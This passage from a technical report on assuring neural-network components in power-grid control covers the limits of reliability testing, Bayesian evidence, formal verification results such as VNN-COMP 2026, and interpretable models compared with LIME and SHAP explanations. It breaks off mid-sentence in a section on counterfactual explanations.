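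For a system that runs continuously, the probability of no failure in *T* hours at a failure rate of *λ* per hour is e^(−*λT*). Setting this to 0.05 gives *T* ≈ 3/*λ*. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still take about 34 years, with no failure and no change to the software.

Two NASA researchers reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993). They also examined two ways of avoiding such long tests. One is to find and fix faults and extrapolate the improvement. They applied this to six experimental programs and found that, even if the trend continued, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Each further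 gain takes longer because the faults that remain are the ones that rarely show up.

The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But nobody can confirm that the failures are independent without testing for joint failures. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail at 10⁻⁴ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁵ per hour. A year's test would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low. In an experiment they cite, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. The same objection applies to a vote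 among several neural networks, which can make the same errors because they share training data.

### What conventional software has besides tests

These 1993 papers are about programs written by people, so the limit on testing isn't unique to AI. Engineers overcome it for conventional software only by adding other kinds of evidence. For the earthing-switch interlock, an engineer can check all eight combinations and needs no statistics. For larger programs, engineers can trace requirements, review the code and analyse the paths through it. Path analysis can sometimes give an exact failure probability.

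The value of this evidence has been in dispute for decades. The aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method gave enough confidence in the numbers. It relied on good development practice instead. British nuclear guidance of the time did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. A plant that needed a lower probability had to have separate protection.

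Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disagree with engineers who cite the 1993 argument as a reason to certify software without any number, and with those who reject probabilities for design faults altogether. If a calculation shows weak grounds for confidence, they argue, that is useful to know before anyone relies on the system. They also object to readers who attribute a universal limit such as 10⁻⁴ to them, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They note that there is little hard evidence of how well good practice works, and that following it mainly supports a belief that the program has no faults, not a belief in any particular failure rate.

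That last point is a problem for system B, because nobody can argue that it is probably free of faults. It has no complete specification, and its developers expect it to make some errors. Apart from any properties mathematicians can prove, nearly all the evidence for its reliability has to come from the test record.

### Simulating faults and sampling rare ones

Computers are now fast enough to run this many tests. Three billion hours, assessed once a minute, come to 180 billion snapshots. At a million snapshots a second, which is feasible for a network as small as system B, the run would take about two days. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini observe that when simulation takes little computing power, the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and the method for judging the answers are right.

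The same formula can be used to estimate what share of real faults the simulator cannot produce. A clean simulated record is no evidence of how the system handles those faults. To estimate the share, engineers can try to reproduce recorded faults that they did not use to build the simulator. If they had 250 such faults and reproduced every one, the share could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. So even a million simulated faults without a miss would not support a claim that the system misses much less than 1.2% of real faults, unless the engineers had good physical reasons to think that the simulator covers everything. The reviewer should also ask for the comparison of scores on simulated and recorded faults, in case the simulated ones are too easy.

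Testers can also choose rare faults deliberately and correct for that selection afterwards. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates why the correction matters with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses mostly cats reports 94% accuracy, and one who uses mostly dogs reports 86%. Weighting the results by the actual numbers of cats and dogs in Germany gives 90.7%. Wiesbrock develops the method for driverless trains, where the groups are combinations of conditions such as track, signals and weather.

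For system B, suppose 1% of real faults are of a rare type, so that one occurs every two years. The company tests 1,000 common faults and 1,000 rare ones, and the detector misses none of the common ones and 50 of the rare ones. The unweighted miss rate is 2.5%. The weighted rate is

0.99 × 0% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.05%

Deliberate sampling has revealed a weakness that would have gone unnoticed for decades in ordinary operation. But if the rare type actually makes up 10% of faults, the weighted miss rate is 0.5%, not 0.05%. The 0.05% figure is also only an estimate, since 1,000 common faults without a miss still leave an upper bound of 0.3% on the miss rate for that group alone.

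The method needs correct weights, a complete list of groups and roughly the same miss rate throughout each group. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can rarely divide a realistic domain finely enough to guarantee a uniform miss rate within each group. A reviewer can double the weight of each rare group to see how much the result changes, and can look for recent faults that fit none of the groups. To test whether a group is too broad, the reviewer can split it by something the testers ignored, such as the make of sensor, and check whether the miss rates of the two halves clearly differ. The company will rarely have 1,000 recorded examples of a rare fault, so most examples will come from a simulator, with the limits already described.

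### Starting from earlier beliefs

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. It then raises the probability of the rates that fit the test results and lowers the others. If the prior assigns more probability to low failure rates, it takes fewer tests to show a given level of reliability.

The simplest prior is uniform and treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *k* successes and no failures, it gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* demands will all succeed. Salako and Muhammad use the claim that the next 46 demands will all succeed with a probability of about 99%. For system B, 46 demands is a little under a year of faults. They compare the uniform prior with a worst-case calculation, in which the assessor states only how likely the failure rate is to lie in each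 of three broad ranges. These probabilities are the same as under the uniform prior, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

| Failures observed | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

With no failures, the company would need 92 years of faults under the uniform prior and 937 years under the worst case. The uniform prior makes detailed assumptions within each range that nobody has justified, even though it looks like an admission of ignorance. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that such priors can be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare.

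A company can try to justify a stronger prior from its supplier's history. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance of failure, and this assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones. They also show that anyone who wants to claim a typical time to failure of a million hours after testing for 1,000 hours must essentially believe the claim before the test begins. A reviewer can check how much a claim depends on the prior by repeating the calculation with a more sceptical one. If the claim no longer holds, the company has to produce evidence for its original prior, because the tests alone don't support the claim.

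### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Suppose the company really had run system B for 60 years and then retrained it. It would like to keep the old record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much of the record survives. If the old version's failure probability is known to be *p*, and an assessor has confidence *c* that the new version is no worse, the new version's expected failure probability could be as high as

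1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*

With *p* = 0.1% and 99% confidence, the result is 1.1%, eleven times the old figure. With 90% confidence, it is about 10%. The results are this high because there is no limit on how much worse the new version could be in the remaining 1% or 10% of cases, so it might miss every fault.

Littlewood and colleagues also find that using the old system's reliability as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even for an assessor who is certain that the new one is better. For example, suppose the old version was equally likely to have a miss rate of 0.01% or 10%. Fifty faults without a miss almost rule out 10%, and the expected miss rate falls to 0.06%. Now suppose the new version is equally likely to have a miss rate of 0.01% or 2%. It is certainly no worse than the old one, but the same test record leaves its expected miss rate at 0.54%, about nine times as high, because 50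 faults without a miss are much weaker evidence against a 2% miss rate than against a 10% one.

For a learned model, the best evidence that a new version is no worse comes from running the old and new versions side by side on stored faults after retraining. If they agree on all 250 faults, they disagree on at most about 1.2% of such faults, so the new version's miss rate is at most that much higher. This holds only if the new version was not trained on those faults, so the reviewer needs the list of training events. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes labelling each piece of evidence with its version and the versions of everything that went into it. A reviewer can then search for results from a model no longer in use.

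A supplier may also offer a record from another company's grid. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) discusses such claims for products that move to an environment they were not developed for. The same model faces different demands on the new grid, so its clean record counts only to the extent that the two grids' faults are similar. If the supplier can't break the record down by type of fault and operating conditions, the reviewer can't tell how similar they are.

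### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

No accepted method yet exists for estimating the probability that an AI component will fail. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds that no major AI framework, including the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework, sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk or provides a method for checking whether a system meets one. Nuclear regulators have said much the same about their own field.

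Levy and Perl propose that an authority should first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes that the system must withstand. A tester then takes inputs that the model classifies correctly, alters each one at random many times and records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can calculate how often the model would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did during the test. Averaging over many inputs gives an overall failure rate with a margin of error. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the estimates came within 1% of exact counts.

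This could be a useful measure of resistance to noise, but it is not a failure probability for system B. It starts from faults the detector already catches, so it leaves out those the detector misses outright. It also excludes conditions outside the chosen range, and the formal guarantee holds only if the scores follow the bell curve. The paper's main example is an automatic braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Reducing the margin of error to 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence would take more than 2 × 10¹⁸ sampled inputs under the inequality the method uses, compared with 4.6 billion under the simple failure-free bound. Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept and say industry has not adopted the method.

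In the meantime, the company can report the plain bound, a miss rate of at most 5.8% at 95% confidence, and the counts behind it, 50 faults with none missed. Its engineers would then have to design the rest of the protection for a detector that might miss one fault in 17.

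## Proving properties of a neural network mathematically

After a year without a missed fault, the company can claim only that system B misses at most 5.8% of faults, because nobody knows how the network handles untested inputs. Formal verification can show how it handles some of them. It is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range.

### What a proof can state

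A provable claim about a network specifies the exact network, a range for each input and a condition on the output. For a voltage controller, the claim might be that it never orders a correction above its limit when the voltage is from 90% to 110% of nominal. For system B, it might be that the fault score is above the alarm threshold whenever a joint is hotter than 100 °C and the other 199 measurements are within their permitted ranges. A robustness claim is narrower. It might be that changing each measurement in one snapshot by up to 1% cannot alter the advice. Proving this rules out adversarial inputs within that distance of the snapshot.

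Engineers give the claim to a program called a verifier. One leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, takes the three parts and a time limit and returns "true", "false" or "unknown", according to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026). When a claim is false, a verifier can often supply a counterexample, an input for which the network breaks the condition. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but checking a proof is much harder.

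### A small proof by hand

Suppose a tiny controller raises the voltage when it is too low. Its input *x* measures how low the voltage is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its output *y* is the correction:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, …), which system B's neurons also use. The engineers want to prove that *y* is never negative, because a negative correction would lower a voltage that is already too low.

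The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and upper limit for the value at each step. For *x* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1. The value of *x* − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(*x* − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The method therefore places *y* between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

This neither proves nor refutes the claim. Reaching −0.5 would require *x* to be 0 in one neuron and 1 in the other. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same *x*.

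The engineers can fix this by splitting the range at 0.5:

| Range of *x* | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(*x* − 0.5) | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | *x* | 0 | *x*, so between 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | *x* | *x* − 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correction is never negative and never exceeds 0.5. A thousand tests would have suggested the same bounds but would not have ruled out a dip between two tested values.

The split was necessary because the neuron ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is undecided, meaning that it is off in one part of the range and on in the other. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so *n* undecided neurons can require 2ⁿ cases. Ten can require 1,024 cases, and 50 can require more than 10¹⁵.

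### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. The paper showed how to turn any instance of a well-known puzzle, finding yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of conditions, into a question about a ReLU network, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly. This makes verification NP-complete, which means that it belongs to a large class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case.

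Many practical cases are much easier than the worst case. The Reluplex program splits a neuron only when it cannot make progress otherwise, and in experiments, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

They tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 neural networks that took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speed of each aircraft. Its output was either "clear of conflict" or advice to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

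Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two of them require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks to which they apply, in about 11 hours of computing time. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower (a low score means good advice). Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and timed out on the other four. For one property, Reluplex found an input on which a network's advice differed from the original table, and the researchers said that retraining would address the error.

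### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Most of the best verifiers now use linear bound propagation. Instead of a lowest and a highest number, the verifier calculates a straight line below each neuron's output and another above it. Both lines depend on the input, so the verifier keeps track of the fact that the neurons share it. In the small controller, ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is 0 at *x* = 0 and 0.5 at *x* = 1, and in between it never rises above the line 0.5*x*. Therefore

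*y* ≥ *x* − 0.5*x* = 0.5*x* ≥ 0

This proves the claim without any split. To prove that *y* never exceeds 0.5, the verifier needs a line below ReLU(*x* − 0.5). The line *x* − 0.5 gives *y* ≤ 0.5. A flat line at 0 is also valid but gives only *y* ≤ *x*, and *x* can be as high as 1. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN therefore search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

In larger networks, the lines are often too loose to settle the claim. The verifier then splits the input range, or an undecided neuron, into two cases and calculates new lines for each. The lines fit better as the parts get smaller, so the verifier sets aside the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the rest. This procedure is called branch and bound. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

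### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The main part of the competition had 3,373 cases, each with its own time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It settled every case involving very small networks that classify sentences, which made up nearly a third of the total. Without those cases, its share is 91%.

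| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per case | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Generator settings for power grids | 4,000 to 680,000 | 10 minutes on average | 68 of 69 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
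| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | up to 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |

Results for the collision-avoidance networks show clear progress since 2017, as three verifiers settled every case within two minutes. But the number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The large image classifier has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner settled all the classifier's cases. In some of those cases only a single pixel could change, which leaves few neurons undecided. The vision transformers contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and the organisers had removed the easy cases from the transformer test. For the traffic-sign networks, all 36 results were counterexamples, so no verifier proved that a property held.

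System B, with 30,301 parameters and only ReLU neurons, is small by these standards. Whether a verifier can prove or disprove a claim about it depends mainly on how wide a range of inputs the claim covers. The large language models behind control-room assistants have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the competition.

### Networks for power systems

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) were the first to verify neural networks for power systems, in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. Their networks classify a grid's operating point as safe or unsafe, in most cases according to whether the grid would stay within its limits after losing any one of a set of lines. A network can do this more than a thousand times faster than the full calculation. To verify a network, they represented each neuron's on or off state as a 1 or 0 and used a standard optimisation program to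 find the smallest change in the operating point that alters the classification, which proves that no smaller change can alter it.

On a test grid with 162 buses, the program found no answer within 50 minutes for a network of 400 neurons. The researchers then set 80% of the weights to zero and retrained the network without losing accuracy, and the program answered the same kind of question in 22 seconds. They also added 1,152 counterexamples to the training data for a nine-bus grid, and accuracy on unseen data rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

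Later work included more of the grid's physics. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) shows how to express the grid's network equations in a form that modern verifiers can process. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) verified neural networks that compute the cheapest generator settings for grids of 57 to 793 buses. During training, they used linear bound propagation to estimate the worst violation of each operating limit over all permitted loads, and penalised it. After training, they proved a maximum violation for every limit, a first for networks of this size. A network verified in this way may still violate a limit, so a reviewer has to compare each maximum with what the equipment can tolerate.

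Giraud and colleagues also found that what a network predicts affects what engineers can prove about it. A network that predicts only generator settings needs a separate program to calculate the resulting voltages and currents. That program works by repeated approximation, and bound propagation cannot pass through it. A network that predicts every voltage directly is easier to verify, but the loads implied by its voltages can differ from the real ones. The researchers accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the whole grid.

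In the 2026 competition, the winning verifier settled all but one of the cases for similar networks. It proved the property in 62 cases and found counterexamples in six. The limits in these cases were set so that a simple search for adversarial inputs found no violation, so that search had missed all six counterexamples.

### What a proof leaves open

The properties to be proved are written by people, who can get them wrong. One of the ten collision-avoidance properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice and the property did not account for that.

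For system B, the most important property is that the score is high whenever a fault is developing, but nobody can state this precisely without a complete specification. Engineers can still write partial requirements. The competition example closest to system B comes from Collins Aerospace, whose networks estimate an aircraft component's remaining life from sensor readings. Its engineers wrote three kinds of property: small changes in the readings should have little effect on the estimate, the estimate should move in the expected direction when readings change, and it should stay within an expected range for given readings. Seven verifiers settled all 62 cases, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for the other 17.

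The company could use the same method to try to prove that system B's score never falls when only a joint's temperature rises. This means comparing two copies of the network given different temperatures, which doubles the number of neurons. Katz and colleagues managed such proofs only for small networks, but the competition's new file format lets engineers state two-copy comparisons directly. Even a successful proof would not lower the 5.8% bound on the miss rate, because it wouldn't show how many real faults the detector catches.

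A robustness proof is easier to obtain but also easier to misread. If system B misses a fault, a proof of robustness around that snapshot shows only that it also misses every similar fault. In the nine-bus study, one network was proven to classify every operating point within 32.7% of the lowest generation and load as safe, but the region that was actually safe extended to only 31.7%. The proof was correct even though the network classified some unsafe points as safe.

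Robustness proofs also cover very little of the input space. Suppose the company proves robustness around all 250 stored faults, for changes of up to 1% of each measurement's range in either direction. If 20 measurements can vary freely, each proof covers 0.02²⁰ of the space, or about 10⁻³⁴. All 250 together cover less than one part in 10³¹.

A proof about a neural network covers only how its outputs depend on the numbers it receives. If a sensor is stuck at 20 °C while the joint is at 100 °C, a proof about inputs of 100 °C or more still holds but doesn't apply, because the network receives 20. The proof also doesn't cover what happens when the output is used. Katz and colleagues proved what advice their networks give, but left for later whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid each other.

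The same gap exists for power grids, where a controller's output changes the grid and the grid's response becomes the controller's next input. *Power System CBFs* (2026) finds that earlier learning-based methods for keeping voltage and frequency within limits give no formal guarantees for the full model of the grid. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) builds a mathematical stability condition into the training of a controller for a small diesel and wind grid. The condition comes from a simplified model, and the paper tests the controller on the full model in simulation rather than proving its stability there.

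### What to ask of a submitted proof

A reviewer should first check that the proof, like the tests, is about the exact file the company will install. The reviewer should then check whether the proof also covers the steps before and after the network, such as converting degrees to a scale from 0 to 1, because a mistake in those steps would make a correct proof about the network irrelevant.

The company should supply each property in plain words next to the version the verifier used. In the competition's format, engineers describe a violation, and the verifier proves the property by showing that no violation exists. Engineers can easily write this condition backwards. An impossible input range, such as one whose minimum exceeds its maximum, is worse because every claim about it is trivially true. The reviewer can catch this by asking the company to run the verifier on an obviously false claim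 about the same range, such as that the fault score never changes. If the verifier "proves" that too, the range is empty or the verifier is faulty.

Verifiers can give wrong results. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed verifier that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Wrong proofs are harder to detect, because the competition accepts a proof unless another verifier produces a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tenth-placed verifier reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the winner reported 123. The 200 proofs may all be correct, but the competition could not confirm this because the test's creators had removed most cases with counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a reviewer can ask for the same result from two verifiers that do not share code.

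A proof may also not hold for the installed network because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the installed network rounds its results. Reluplex also rounded, to save time, and its creators acknowledged that they therefore could not guarantee its answers. The company can allow for rounding errors by proving a slightly stronger claim, such as that the score exceeds the alarm threshold by at least 0.001, if its engineers can show that the errors are smaller than that margin.

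The reviewer also needs to know how many claims the verifier proved, refuted and left undecided. A company that reports 900 proofs may have left out 100 cases in which the verifier ran out of time, and those are likely to include the ones closest to the alarm threshold. The reviewer should then compare the proved range with the past year's measurements. If 8% of the snapshots fall outside it, the proof did not apply for about 29 days of the year, and the company needs a run-time monitor to detect such moments and a plan for handling them.

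## Explaining the outputs of predictive models

Suppose system B recommends disconnecting a line on a hot afternoon. The test record shows how often such recommendations have been right, and a proof may establish how the system's score behaves over some range of inputs. The maintenance engineer still can't determine from either one which of the 200 measurements led to this recommendation.

To find out, the company could replace the network with an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Or it could keep the network as a black box and use a separate method to explain each output after the network has run. This is called a post hoc explanation, and its faithfulness is how well it matches what the network computed.

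### Additive models and small trees

A generalised additive model calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up:

output = *b* + *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + … + *g*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

In linear regression every *g* is a straight line, but here each one can be a curve that the training program fits to the data. An additive version of system A might start from an average demand of 4,000 megawatts, add 600 for the heat, subtract 300 because it is Sunday and subtract 50 because demand has been low all week. The forecast is then 4,250 megawatts. The contributions are exact because the model computes the forecast by adding them. An engineer can also plot the temperature curve and check that it rises at both ends because of heating and air conditioning.

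Microsoft Research developed a leading modern version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It builds each curve from many tiny decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that an EBM gives an exact account of each prediction as well as an overall picture of the model. An EBM can also include terms that depend on two inputs at once, such as temperature and day of the week.

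A small decision tree for system B might first check whether the joint is more than 30 °C hotter than the joints beside it, and then whether the line is carrying less than half its rated current. If both are true, the tree would recommend disconnection, because the load can't account for the heat. A tree with six levels of questions has at most 64 outcomes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026), which compared 16 interpretable methods, limited its trees to six levels because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of branching points.

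A tree also makes some of the conventional evidence available again. The model treats all snapshots that reach the same outcome alike, so testers can group inputs again. Reviewers can read each path and check whether it makes engineering sense. The drawback is that the thresholds are sharp, so temperature differences of 29.9 °C and 30.1 °C can lead to opposite advice.

Both kinds of model become hard to read as they grow. An additive version of system B would have 200 curves, and allowing interactions between pairs of inputs could add up to 19,900 more terms. To keep it readable, the engineers would first have to condense the measurements into a few meaningful quantities, such as the temperature difference between neighbouring joints.

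### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that an explanation of a black box has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box for every input, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

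An explanation can also predict a model's output correctly but identify the wrong inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may use only those. Similarly, a simple model might reproduce system B's alarms from the air temperature, even though the network responds to line current, which rises in hot weather.

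Rudin argues that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate. The evidence includes a project to predict failures on New York City's power grid, in which the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Because the researchers could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

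Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) took the opposite view in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They accept that interpretable models are sometimes just as accurate, but consider requiring them "often a severe limitation". The objection is strongest for images. A solar forecasting model that uses satellite images, for example, can't usefully have one curve per pixel, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in image analysis, though some forms of interpretability are possible without losing them.

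Interpretable models can also mislead. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can show very different curves. An engineer who sees a dip in the temperature curve of an explainable boosting machine (EBM) has learned how that model makes predictions, but the grid itself may not behave that way.

Interpretable models also face a commercial obstacle. Rudin notes that a supplier who charges for each prediction has little reason to sell a model that customers could copy onto an index card. A utility that wants an interpretable model may have to ask for one in the tender or build its own.

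### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

The best current measurements come from a public benchmark of tabular data. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51. They rank methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the November 2026 scores of 99 methods, including XGBoost, a widely used black box that adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

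| Method | Elo score | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (highest score) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 34.6% |

XGBoost's 116-point lead over the EBM means that it should win on about two datasets in three, though the last column shows that its margin is small. It should win about three times in five on the 38 datasets where the task is to predict a category, and about six times in seven on the 13 where the task is to predict a number, as in system A's forecast. Rudin's claim therefore still holds up fairly well against the black boxes of 2018, but much less well against the leaders of 2026, most of which are large networks pretrained on many other tables.

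Additive models do better in other comparisons. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) collected results on 430 datasets from 143 papers and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, but this advantage shrank over the years. However, the review's threshold for a large network is 150 parameters, far fewer than system B has. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) tested several additive models, and Billa and colleagues regard the results as strong evidence against a general trade-off.

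These results don't settle which kind of model is better for system B, because Erickson and colleagues deliberately left out anomaly detection and data in which one row depends on earlier rows, as most sensor readings do. The company has to train both kinds of model and compare them on the same held-out faults. With 50 faults a year, it will often find no clear difference. For example, the network might catch five faults that the EBM misses, while the EBM catches none that the network misses. If the two were equally good, a result this one-sided, in either direction, would still come up one time in 16. A supplier who says that a black box performs well enough to justify its opacity should be able to show a bigger difference.

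### An additive forecast for a grid operator

Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, built an additive forecaster with MISO, which operates the transmission grid across 15 US states. They trained it on three years of hourly demand for 37 utilities and tested it on the first nine months of 2021. Its average percentage error was 4.21%, compared with 5.53% for XGBoost. Its lead was much smaller on a second measure, which divides each utility's error by that of a naive forecast that repeats the demand of 48 hours earlier. The additive model scored 0.58 on this measure and XGBoost 0.59. The additive model was therefore at least as accurate as XGBoost on both measures, but the team did not test a large neural network.

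The forecast is the sum of a long-term trend, seasonal patterns, holidays, forecast temperature and recent demand. In one week in June, the temperature component added a great deal to the forecast on days that reached 38 °C, and the recent-demand component lowered Saturday's forecast because Friday's demand had been unexpectedly low. An operator who knew that a closed factory had caused Friday's dip could add the missing demand back to Saturday's forecast. If the operator saw only the total, they would have to guess how much to correct it.

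This model is only partly interpretable. The temperature and recent-demand components are neural networks, so an operator can see how many megawatts recent demand contributed, but not how the network calculated that number from 15 days of hourly readings. Because the model only adds its components together, it applies the same weekend correction in a heatwave as in mild weather. Triebe and colleagues accept this limit because fixing it would make the forecast harder to interpret. They use examples to argue that operators could make better corrections, but did not test this in a control room.

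### Local surrogates (LIME)

If the company keeps its neural network, it can fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one snapshot. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the best-known method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many copies of the snapshot with small random changes and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents the slopes of that model as the explanation.

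An explanation that fits a straight line to a model's outputs for altered copies of an input depends on how close those copies are to the original. For example, a fault score might stay at 0 up to 80 °C and then rise by one point per degree. For a joint at 75 °C, if all the copies are within 2 °C of the original, the slope is 0 and temperature appears not to matter. If the copies are spread evenly from 55 °C to 95 °C, the best-fitting line rises by 0.32 points per degree. Both slopes are correct for their own range, so an engineer needs to know the range to interpret either one.

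The copies are random, so a second run gives slightly different slopes. Many copies may also be physically impossible. The network never saw such inputs in training, and its responses to them are weak evidence of how it handles real ones.

### Shapley values (SHAP)

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts with no inputs known, reveals them one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. Because these changes depend on the order, it averages them over all possible orders.

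Suppose a model has two inputs, joint temperature (A) and line current (B). Its baseline output, when neither is known, is 10. The output is 30 when only A is known, 20 when only B is known and 60 when both are known.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The contributions of 30 and 20 add up to 50, exactly the difference between the output and the baseline.

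But a neural network can't run with an input missing. When only the temperature is treated as known, the software has to fill in a value for the current. It might draw currents from all past snapshots, or only from those in which the joint was equally hot. Currents in the second group are higher because a heavy load heats the joint. Both choices are defensible. Suppose the higher currents raise the output for A alone from 30 to 50 and the other three values stay the same. A now adds 40 and B adds 10 in either order, so the split is 40 and 10, although the model, the snapshot and the output of 60 have not changed. An explanation that gives Shapley values without the fill-in rule is therefore incomplete.

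Shapley values are also easy to misread. A Shapley value is an input's share of the total, averaged over the orders in which inputs can be added, not the effect of changing that input. In the first calculation, A's value is 30, but removing A lowers the output by 40, from 60 to 20.

With 200 inputs there are 2²⁰⁰ combinations, so for a neural network the software normally tries only a random sample of them. This makes SHAP results vary between runs as well.

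### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose the fault score is

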